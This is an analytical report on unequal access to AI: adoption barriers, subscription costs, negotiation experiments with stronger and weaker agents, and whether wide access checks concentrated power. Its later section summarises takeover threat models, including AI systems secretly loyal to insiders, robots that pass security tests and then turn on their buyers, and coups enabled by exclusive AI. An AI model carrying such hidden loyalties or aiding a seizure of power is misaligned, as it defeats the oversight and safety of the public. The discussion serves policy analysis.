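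South Korea is perhaps the best evidence that language matters on its own. Mreža puts the country's rate of AI use at 25.9% in the first half of 2025, and a year later it had reached 40.6%. Koreans had excellent internet access throughout, so better connections can't explain the rise. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) partly attributes Asia's growth in AI use to better performance in Asian languages. New products and government promotion may also have contributed. Speakers of Amharic or Quechua are likely to wait longer for similar improvements than speakers of Korean, because they are a smaller and poorer market.

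Price starts to matter once a person wants more than the free version. At the start of 2026, OpenAI sold ChatGPT in the United States at $8, $20 and $200 a month. Each higher plan had a larger allowance, and the more expensive ones also offered stronger models. Companies change these allowances often and tend to describe them vaguely, as "more" or "extended". In a country with an average income of $1,100 a year, near the top of the World Bank's low-income group, the $20 plan would take 22% of an average person's income. The 5-gigabyte broadband plan would cost even more, about $27 a month, although mobile data may be cheaper.

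Even firms that can afford access sometimes can't buy it. The World Bank reports that firms in some countries struggle to obtain foreign currency or can't use a credit card to buy tokens from a foreign provider. Usually only larger and more advanced firms find a way around these problems.

Unlike the other barriers, legal availability is all or nothing. A good internet connection doesn't help someone who lives in a country the developer doesn't serve, or who wants a model that only approved customers may use. Usage data are also worst where this barrier applies. Our World in Data names Russia, Iran and parts of China as places with limited coverage, and American AI companies have withheld their products from all three.

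The main barriers depend on the goal. The data suggest that the main barriers to first use are devices, connections and basic skills in the poorest countries, and language and knowledge in many middle-income ones. Price and permission matter most for use of the best models, and they also exclude many people in rich countries. A programme that pays for subscriptions addresses the price barrier, so it will mainly help people who have already overcome the others.

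### Ways of widening access

Free plans have done the most so far to widen access. They are open to anyone with a device and an internet connection in a country the company serves. The company funds them from paid subscriptions, investors' money or advertising, and gains users who may pay later. Free users typically get either limited use of the better model or a smaller model. In November 2025, OpenAI offered new users in India its cheapest paid plan, ChatGPT Go, free for a year, which is long enough for people to come to depend on it.

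Governments have also negotiated with AI companies on behalf of their residents, but early reports of these agreements are unreliable about what people received. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates. News outlets around the world reported that every resident would get ChatGPT Plus, the $20 plan, for free. OpenAI's announcement promised only to make ChatGPT available nationwide and did not mention free subscriptions. The agreement also does not explain the country's place at the top of Microsoft's ranking, since Mreža gives a rate of 59.4% for the first half of 2025, when the agreement was at most a few weeks old.

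Estonia made a narrower agreement with OpenAI. Its AI Leap programme began in the autumn of 2025 and set out to give about 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades a version of ChatGPT made for education, and to train their teachers. The state and private donors share the cost. The programme covers a small group, but it gives every student in that group the same tool, and it addresses skill as well as price by training teachers. Estonia could do this cheaply because its schools already had computers and fast internet.

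In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access, according to the World Bank. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, was built for these conditions and works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. In one of the better measured results, students who used it in two 30-minute sessions a week for eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per student. A $20 monthly subscription would cost $160 over the same period.

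The gain may not be the same everywhere. Rori teaches one subject in supervised sessions, and results from a single programme often shrink when a government extends it to a whole country. The World Bank also warns that students who rely too much on AI may fail to learn the basics it is supposed to teach, and recommends that teachers stay closely involved. Still, Rori's results suggest that many people would gain more from a cheap tool that works on the phone they own than from an account with a frontier model. There is less evidence in health care, where only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

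Cheaper phones would widen access to AI without any AI policy. When Kenya removed its 16% value-added tax on mobile handsets, purchases more than tripled, and the share of people with a phone grew by 50–70%, according to the World Bank. Letting people pay for a device in instalments also helps, and the World Bank estimates that this benefits the average user in developing countries as much as a 3.4–6% rise in annual income would. Users pay most of the cost in both cases, though the state also loses some revenue when it removes the tax.

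Governments can also fund their own models. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with open weights and training data that cover more than a thousand languages. Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia adapt existing open models to regional languages. The World Bank reports that such models can sometimes outperform the largest global ones in local languages. Anyone may use these publicly funded models, and no foreign company can withdraw them.

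These models are not at the frontier, and few governments could afford to build one that is. Five American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's yearly output. The World Bank concludes that building frontier models is unrealistic for most developing countries in the near term, and that they should first adopt and adapt existing tools. That advice makes sense for a ministry with a limited budget, but people in those countries will still depend on companies they do not control for anything a smaller model can't do.

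Public computing usually means chips that a government owns or rents and offers to researchers and start-ups at a low price. India's government offers them subsidised chip time at less than a dollar an hour. In September 2025 California passed a law to plan CalCompute, a public cluster that had been part of an earlier bill Governor Newsom vetoed. These programmes let more people develop or adapt AI, but a care worker or a student benefits only if somebody uses the chips to build something for them. The World Bank advises governments to balance support for data centres against spending on basic infrastructure where many people still lack reliable power.

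### What a universal plan would cost

A $20 monthly plan costs $240 a year, so giving one to 8 billion people would cost $1.92 trillion a year at list price. That is slightly more than Mexico's annual output and about two and a half times what the five American companies plan to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The bill changes a great deal with the number of people and the price of the service:

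| Who is covered | $20 a month | $5 a month | $5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (8 billion) | $1,920 billion | $480 billion | $40 billion |
| Low- and middle-income countries (6.8 billion) | $1,632 billion | $408 billion | $34 billion |
| People who already have the basics (4 billion) | $960 billion | $240 billion | $20 billion |
| One billion people | $240 billion | $60 billion | $5 billion |

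The third row comes from an estimate in Microsoft's first diffusion report that nearly 4 billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Buying them subscriptions now would waste $960 billion a year. The last column uses the price of the Ghanaian tutor, which is a much narrower service than a general chatbot.

List prices probably overstate what a government would pay. A company that sells to a whole population saves on marketing, and many people would hardly use their accounts. *The Guardian* reported in August 2025 that Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed providing ChatGPT Plus to everyone in the UK for up to £2 billion, though Kyle reportedly never took the idea very seriously. That is at most about £29 a year for each of the UK's roughly 69 million people, compared with a list price of £240. The same 88% discount would reduce the worldwide bill to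 about $230 billion.

The cost can also be estimated from per-token prices. Suppose a guaranteed minimum covers twenty exchanges a day, each with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the early-2025 prices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this would cost 18 cents per person a day, or about $5.40 a month. Covering 8 billion people would cost $526 billion a year if everyone used the full allowance, or $53 billion with a model a tenth as expensive. Long conversations would cost more because the model has to process the earlier messages again with each new one.

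All these figures assume that companies could supply the service at today's prices. Eight billion accounts would be eight times as many as ChatGPT has, and most of its users are on free plans with low usage limits. Buying that many accounts at once would exceed the supply of chips and electricity and raise prices for everyone. A guarantee of access would have to expand over several years, probably starting with schools, clinics and libraries, which can share accounts. The figures also leave out the cost of phones, electricity and internet connections, without which subscriptions are useless to the people who most need help.

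### Cheaper AI and the frontier gap

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a widely used knowledge test. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%. If prices keep falling at this rate, a guaranteed minimum that is unaffordable today could be cheap in a few years, so $1.92 trillion may not be a permanent obstacle.

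But a guarantee of GPT-3.5 would be of little interest now, because newer models are much better. Falling prices let poor users afford better models, but don't necessarily bring them closer to the best one available. Suppose the newest model always costs $200 a month to use, and the price of any existing model falls to a tenth each year. Someone who can spend $20 a month will always use last year's best model. Her model improves every year, but her frontier gap stays at twelve months, and the gap for someone who can spend $2 a month stays at two years.

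Under these assumptions, the gap in years is log(*P*/*b*) / log(*d*), where *P* is the price of the newest model, *b* is the user's budget and *d* is the factor by which the price of a given model falls each year. If prices fell a hundredfold each year instead of tenfold, the user with $20 would be only six months behind. If the newest model cost $2,000 a month, perhaps because it works for hours on each task, she would be two years behind, even with older models still getting tenfold cheaper each year. The gap in capability can grow while the gap in months stays constant, if each year's improvement is larger than the last.

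Falling prices do not close the quantity gap either, because a tenfold fall gives ten times as many tokens both to the person with $20 and to the person with $200. To narrow the frontier gap, a policy would have to raise the budgets of the people who have least to spend faster than the price of the newest model rises, or cut the price of older models faster than the market does. Neither would help with a model that its developer keeps for internal use or sells only to approved customers, because ordinary users cannot buy it at any price.

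## Does a better model put its user ahead of others?

A person whose model is a year behind the frontier gets less done than she could. She may also lose out when she bargains or competes with people who have better models, and a guaranteed minimum would not remove that disadvantage. The best direct test of this so far is a week-long market that Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025, in which AI agents traded employees' belongings.

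### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with 69 staff volunteers, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented.

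Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't learn about this difference until after the final survey. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met and handed over the goods.

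The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as the seller of a given item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
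| Price paid as the buyer of a given item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so a better model was worth about 12–13% of the price on either side of a sale. The two extra deals are also a large difference, since the average participant in the real market took part in about 5.4, counting each deal once for the buyer and once for the seller. But Opus agents may have taken some of the extra deals from Haiku agents in the same market, in which case those deals added nothing to the total.

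In a narrower comparison, Anthropic looked at 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus, which asked for $60 and had several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect of the buyer's model in the item-by-item estimate, so the two groups of deals probably involved different goods as well.

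If the buyer and seller both upgrade from Haiku to Opus, their advantages nearly cancel out, and the expected price changes by only 23 cents. As far as prices go, then, the better model was almost purely a positional good, since a buyer who keeps Haiku while the seller upgrades pays $2.68 more, even though her own model is as good as it was before.

The participants hardly seemed to notice the gap. They rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. The participants gave these ratings after seeing their results from all four markets, which is more than a real customer would see. Anthropic concludes that people on the losing side of such a gap might not realise it.

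That conclusion is plausible, but part of the evidence for it is weak. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked the Opus results higher. With so few people, the usual threshold for statistical significance was 20, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference for Opus. People also care about things other than price, so someone who is glad to be rid of a broken bike may not mind getting $27 less for it.

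The experiment has other limits. The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues for small sums, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the trades, and it notes that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. It compared only its own best and smallest models, and it charges more for the better one. But the volunteers had little reason to exploit one another, and a company that depends on such deals would probably push harder.

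### Other tests of unequal agents

Stronger models also get better deals in simulations, though the size of the advantage varies. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest negotiators. Compared with a second copy of DeepSeek-R1, weaker models paid 1–2% more when buying from it and took in 7–14% less when selling to it. On a $30,000 car, paying 2% more means an extra $600.

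The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 on the other side, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with only 2.6 for the buyer's model. A weak agent therefore hurts a user who is selling something, such as a car, more than one who is buying. Weak agents also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, which can run on a personal computer, agreed to deals above its user's budget about 12% of the time.

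All these models are now old, but newer ones also differ in how well they negotiate. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models available in late 2025 and found that they had not converged. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents both as a buyer and as a seller. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, even though general benchmarks put it close to GPT-4.1. Opening offers strongly predicted final prices, which may help explain the two prices of the ruby.

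Models still differed in how well they bargained for their users in 2026. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range on average and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. A buyer who accepted every opening quote would have kept 50%, so even the weakest model gained by negotiating, at least with these suppliers. The result depended about four times as much on which model was buying as on how the supplier behaved.

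However, a more capable model is not always a better negotiator, so a customer who pays for the model at the top of a general benchmark may still get a poor one. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models, compared with 48% for Google's Gemini.

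The difference in reliability was much larger. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. For someone with a cheap agent, a deal that loses money may be a bigger risk than a slightly worse price.

There is also evidence that other people's agents can help those who don't use one. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips, whose values differed from player to player. In each game, the whole group could use the same AI as an adviser that proposed trades, a coach that commented on the player's own proposals, or a delegate that acted alone. Only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. Players who traded without the delegate's help gained 21.6% more, because the delegates proposed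 trades that were better for both sides.

This shows that bargaining can create value as well as divide it, though not that unequal agents are harmless, since every player had access to the same model. In the simulation by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, buyer and seller negotiated only over price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. A negotiation over delivery dates, quantities and warranties leaves more room for both to gain, and a person with a weak agent might still benefit even if the other side took the larger share.

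### When AI narrows gaps between people

Studies of AI at work often find that it helps weaker workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers got faster and did better work, while the most skilled got only slightly faster and did slightly worse work. In Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's 2023 experiment on professional writing tasks, ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers.

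*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some of them received an AI mentor, built on GPT-4, that they could consult through WhatsApp. It had no effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained roughly 15–20%, while those who had been struggling did 8–10% worse than they would have without it. (The exact figures changed between versions of the paper.)

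In both cases people used AI as a tool for their own work, and everyone with access had the same tool, so something else must explain the difference. A support worker has a specific problem to solve, receives a specific reply to send, and hears from the customer if it fails. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase her profits gets several suggestions, has to decide which suit her shop, and may not find out for months whether she chose well. AI probably narrows gaps when it supplies the judgement that weaker workers lack, and widens them when people need that judgement to use it well.

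Both studies compare people who have a tool with people who don't, so neither shows what happens when some people have better models than others. The support study is therefore a good argument for giving everybody the same assistant, but it isn't grounds for reassurance about a world in which some people have much better ones. If the company had given the assistant only to its senior staff, the gap between senior and junior workers would probably have grown.

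Sharp and colleagues also question whether AI would still narrow gaps once agents carry out whole workflows with little human input, because the studies that found this effect looked at tools that a person uses step by step. With such tools, the result depends on both the user's skill and the model's quality. Under full delegation, the user's skill could matter less and the model's quality more.

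In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to bargain hard and others told them to be nice. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Once an agent did the negotiating, being a tough negotiator gave people little advantage, but having Opus as the agent still helped. In *Choose Your Agent*, players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored good proposals, which they could not do once a delegate had taken over. Delegation could therefore be more equal than tool use if everyone had the same model. If they don't, the advantage may shift from skilled people to those who can afford a better model.

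Other experiments suggest that the user's skill will keep mattering. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) let people write instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that results varied more between these agents than between people who bargained in person. Among the factors Liang and Xu varied, how patient an agent was told to be accounted for 90% of the variation in how the gains were split. Changing that setting is free, but users have to know that it matters and which value suits their side of the deal. The experiments differ too much to say which result is typical, and Project Deal's participants, who work at an AI company, may have been unusually similar in how well they write instructions.

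### Contests and private tasks

The experiments on unequal agents involve bargaining. Whether their results apply to other uses depends on how much one user's success leaves another worse off.

Job applications are close to a pure contest. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for one job, so each has a 1% chance. Ten of them then buy a model that doubles their chances relative to everyone else's. Each of the ten now has a 1.8% chance, and each of the other ninety has 0.9%. If the ninety buy it too, everyone is back to 1% but has paid for the model. The employer might gain if the applications became more informative, but would lose if they all began to read alike.

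Financial trading is similar, since most of the profit from a slightly better short-term forecast comes from whoever took the other side of the trade. The public benefits somewhat from more accurate prices, but a firm that acts a second before its rivals adds very little to that benefit. Unlike a tenant whose landlord sues her, an investor can mostly stay out of this contest by buying and holding an index fund.

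In litigation, the quality of one side's model relative to the other's matters when the two sides argue over the evidence. But people without lawyers can also lose because they miss a deadline, file the wrong form or never learn that they have a defence. A tenant with a basic AI agent could avoid many of these losses, however good her landlord's agent was. The first improvement in her AI may therefore help her far more than the next one, even against an opponent.

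In medicine, one patient's correct diagnosis does not make another's wrong. A weak model can do great harm by missing a serious illness, but it would do the same harm if nobody had a better one, so the patient only needs a model that is good enough. Similarly, the students in Ghana who gained nearly a year of learning from a text-message tutor would know just as much mathematics if students elsewhere had a better tutor.

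These uses can sometimes become contests. Patients compete for appointments, and a patient's agent may have to argue with an insurer's agent about who pays. Tutoring becomes partly a contest when a university ranks applicants and admits a fixed number. Policymakers have to consider each use separately, because health and education both include private tasks and contests. A guaranteed minimum can be enough for private tasks if it is set high enough, but in contests it leaves a gap that the remaining remedies are meant to address.

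### Remedies for unequal agents

The most common proposal is still a baseline agent for everyone. Sharp and colleagues discuss a version called universal basic agency, under which all citizens are entitled to an adequate agent, even if some people have stronger agents or more of them. They leave open whether governments should provide a public agent or subsidise private ones, and warn that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition.

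A baseline would mainly prevent bad mistakes. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, moving users from the weakest class of models to the middle class would have cut the rate of loss-making contracts from 19.2% to 0.6%. An automatic check that rejects any contract below cost might achieve much of this more cheaply, if the user knows her costs. But even users of Haiku 4.5, already a capable baseline agent, did $2–3 worse on a typical deal than Opus users. To eliminate that difference, the baseline would have to be as good as the best agent on the other side, which is close to requiring an equal share.

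Another idea is to match agents of similar quality, much as chess tournaments group players by rating. Assigning the ratings is one problem. Ríos and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet was one of the best sellers in their tests but a clearly weaker buyer, so it would need at least two ratings. Users could also disguise a strong agent as a weak one to get easier opponents. Matching would also shrink the market. If half the sellers of used bikes have strong agents, a buyer with a weak agent can choose from only half the bikes. And matching wouldn't help a customer who has to deal with her bank or her only local electricity company, whatever agent they use.

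Changing the rules of the exchange looks more promising, because it can reduce the reward for clever bargaining. The simplest rule is a fixed price for every customer. Auctions can have a similar effect. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a buyer does best to bid what the item is worth to her. If she bids less, she may lose an item she would have bought at the final price, and if she bids more, she may pay more than it is worth to her. Her agent only has to work out how much she values the item, though that can still be difficult. In the real market of Project Deal, an Opus agent bought one participant a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

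*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends this kind of market design for AI agents. It notes that existing technical standards let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but none determines who gets the resource when many agents want it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power and datasets. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal purchasing power dividing up resources by auction. Equal budgets would stop users from outbidding others just because they are richer, but they would not make agents equally good at deciding what to bid for, or cover private sales of things like cars and flats.

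An agent also needs permission to act, and online platforms can now block customers' agents through technical barriers or their terms of service. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that a person entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. They report that a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule requiring agents to have the platform's authorisation as well as the user's. Under such a rule, a shop could negotiate with its own powerful agent while turning away its customers' agents. A right to send an agent wouldn't make the two sides equal, but without it a baseline agent is of little use where people would most want one.

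These remedies will be hard to target if people don't notice when they are losing, because few will complain. Regulators would have to measure the gap themselves. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents on standard tasks, and strong and weak agents in controlled strategic interactions. Such tests would cost little compared with a universal subscription, and they could show whether the 12–13% advantage in Project Deal also appears when people deal with landlords or insurers.

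Current law offers little help even where the gap is known. Sharp and colleagues point out that a person may lose through many small disadvantages, without any single wrong she could take to court. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act addresses access to AI's benefits mainly through non-binding provisions, such as encouraging developers to make systems usable by people with limited digital skills. The Act's binding rules on fairness concern the decisions that AI systems make about people, for example in hiring or education. A person who got $38 for her bike because her agent was weaker than her neighbours' agents would probably have no claim under those rules.

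## Would wide access keep power from concentrating?

The political argument for equal access is that, without it, a small group with sole use of the best AI could take over a company, an industry or a country, and nobody else would be strong enough to stop it. That would be a much larger loss than the few dollars a person might lose on a bicycle because her AI agent is weaker than her neighbour's. If the argument is right, even people who never want to use AI have a reason to care who has access to it.

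### Doing without other people's cooperation

Rulers and owners have always needed other people to carry out their decisions. A general needs soldiers and a tax office needs clerks, and those soldiers and clerks can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work, including the soldiers' if it controlled drones and other weapons. Anyone with sole control of such AI could act without anybody else's consent. The argument for wide access is that if many people held comparable systems, they could detect and resist an attempt to seize power, and rulers would again face a check.

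That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because wide access would not preserve people's power to block their rulers by refusing to cooperate. The soldiers of 1991 could stop the coup by doing nothing, but a citizen with an excellent AI has nothing to withhold from rulers who no longer need her work. She can use it to find out what they are planning, organise with others or protect her computer from attack, but this helps only if her side is strong enough to resist them.

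*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could help people seize power. A head of state or a military commander could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass security tests and later turn on the government that bought them. A few insiders with exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking could gain enough power to stage a coup. Exclusive access could also help with a traditional coup, for example by revealing legal weaknesses in a constitution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the extreme case from *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which one person directs millions of superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any human).

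Wide access mainly addresses the danger of a few people having exclusive use of advanced AI. It does not change who controls an army's robots. If a developer built a secret loyalty into a popular model, wide access would spread it, although more users might also notice odd behavior.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, make and enforce rules against misuse, and audit their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Sharing with multiple stakeholders is a much smaller step than giving everyone access. A company could give its best model to a legislature's oversight committee, the courts and a few outside auditors, so no group would have exclusive use of it. Far fewer people would have access to its dangerous capabilities than after a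 general release.

A short lead may be enough for a takeover if AI starts to speed up its own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose the leader's capability after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*), and a rival follows the same path a year later, at 1/(11 − *t*). The leader starts 10% ahead. It is 20% ahead after five years and has twice the rival's capability after nine. About five weeks before the ten-year mark, it has eleven times the rival's capability. Under exponential growth, it would have stayed 10% ahead throughout. No real system could follow this formula to the end, since it gives infinite capability at ten years. But it shows why guaranteeing the public access to last year's model might be an adequate check on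 power now but do very little to limit it later.

### Howard's warning and OpenAI's principle

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching organisation fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license the development of the strongest models. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of misuse, any more than a computer or a pen. A regulator who insisted on safe models would end up allowing the public only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT, while a few insiders kept the full model. Those insiders could retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their advantage would grow. Other people who wanted power would try to steal the weights, spend the roughly $100 million he thought it took to train a model, or get jobs at the AI companies and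 the licensing body.

Howard compared wide access with universal education and the vote, and argued that most people would use powerful models to create and to protect. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of models, not their development. He thought volunteers might train powerful models together on their gaming computers, but a few companies with huge data centres still build the most advanced ones. That makes his worry about concentration more pressing and his remedy harder to carry out.

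OpenAI has the same fear but proposes almost the opposite remedy. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way. His principle of democratisation is that everyone should have access to AI and that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about it. But OpenAI mostly sells the narrow service that Howard objected to. As The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes, Altman's alternative to concentration is users equipped with AGI rather than a range of competing providers, which lets OpenAI stay at the centre.

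At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman called democratisation "the only fair and safe path forward", according to Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026). He added that some people would accept effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer, but he would not. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he also warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

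The word "safe" here makes access part of safety instead of a rival to it. Altman and Pachocki likewise called a future with broadly distributed power safer, arguing that concentrated power makes societies fragile. Yet OpenAI does not appear to think access is enough. In New Delhi, Altman also asked for urgent regulation and suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wants Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models and to have officials monitor progress towards self-improving AI. *Our principles* even allows for periods in which OpenAI would trade some of its users' empowerment for resilience.

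### What developers use before the public does

Developers always have their new models before anyone else. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In 2026, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's staff apparently worked with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 before customers could, and OpenAI's staff did the same with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that it spent the six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements to GPT-4, so a delay doesn't prove that a developer is hoarding its model. But even a delay that makes the public version safer gives insiders a head start.

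Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest example from 2026. Anthropic published test results for the model, including a large jump in hacking ability, while it was still unreleased. Charnock and colleagues report that staff had by then used it widely during the later stages of its development, and that the company estimated it made them four times as productive on average. This is the company's own figure, and research would speed up by less than that if experiments still had to wait for chips. Rivals also have AI, and if the best public model doubled the output of a competitor's staff, Anthropic's advantage per employee would be a factor of two.

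For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected the models to stay internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on the government.

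The most common reason for expecting secrecy (raised in 12 interviews) was that a company would not want to speed up its competitors. Ten participants mentioned scarce chips. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would be foolish to sell that computing to the public for $200,000. However, ten participants thought the need for revenue and investment would force companies to release their models. Another participant described a middle course, in which a company trains a very strong model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models distilled from it. The public would get regular improvements but never the strongest model. The sample may overstate how widely researchers hold these views, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the interviewers chose some of them for their work on self-improving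 AI.

The law does little to help outsiders measure the gap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for information on how a model "has been used and is expected to be used". Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. They suggest reporting how much computing these models receive, how their abilities differ from those of public models, and roughly how many employees can use them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, an internal system may also escape regulation because the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear.

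### Access that someone else controls

Customers can use a hosted model only as long as the company allows it. In a struggle for power, the company, or a government able to give it orders, could close the accounts of journalists, opposition parties and rival firms just when they needed them most. It could instead give them worse answers, which customers can't easily detect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that failures at these companies could hit many firms at once. A deliberate shutdown could do the same. Open weights remove this dependence, but they also remove the developer's safeguards.

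Equal access per person also does little about unequal computing power, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identifies as the reason a few companies dominate the field. Suppose everyone has the same model, and a company with a million chips uses 400,000 for its 4,000 employees and the rest to serve a billion users. Each employee then has 100 chips running around the clock, while each user gets on average about 52 seconds of one chip's time a day, a ratio of about 167,000 to one. These figures are invented, but the ratio would still be about 1,670 to one if the company kept only 0.66% of its chips for its staff.

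The users in the example have more computing in total than the company, but a billion people do not act together. If a trade union's million members pooled their entire shares, they would have 600 chips, the same number as six of the company's employees. Giving extra computing to a newspaper's investigations desk or a parliament's budget office would probably check power better than spreading the same amount over the whole population.

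Wide access still helps somewhat against the abuse of power. People who use capable models know roughly what the models can do, so it is harder for a government or company to deceive them about it. Most abuse also falls far short of a coup, and a fairly ordinary model can help people investigate it. Someone who suspects that her mayor is steering contracts to his brother can use one to read ten years of council accounts, even if the mayor has more computing power.

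### Courts, audits and rival owners

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe. It says the consequences depend on whether the people in charge are accountable and whether others can contest their decisions. It adds that anyone who claims concentration would lead to catastrophe must also explain why the available means of correction would fail.

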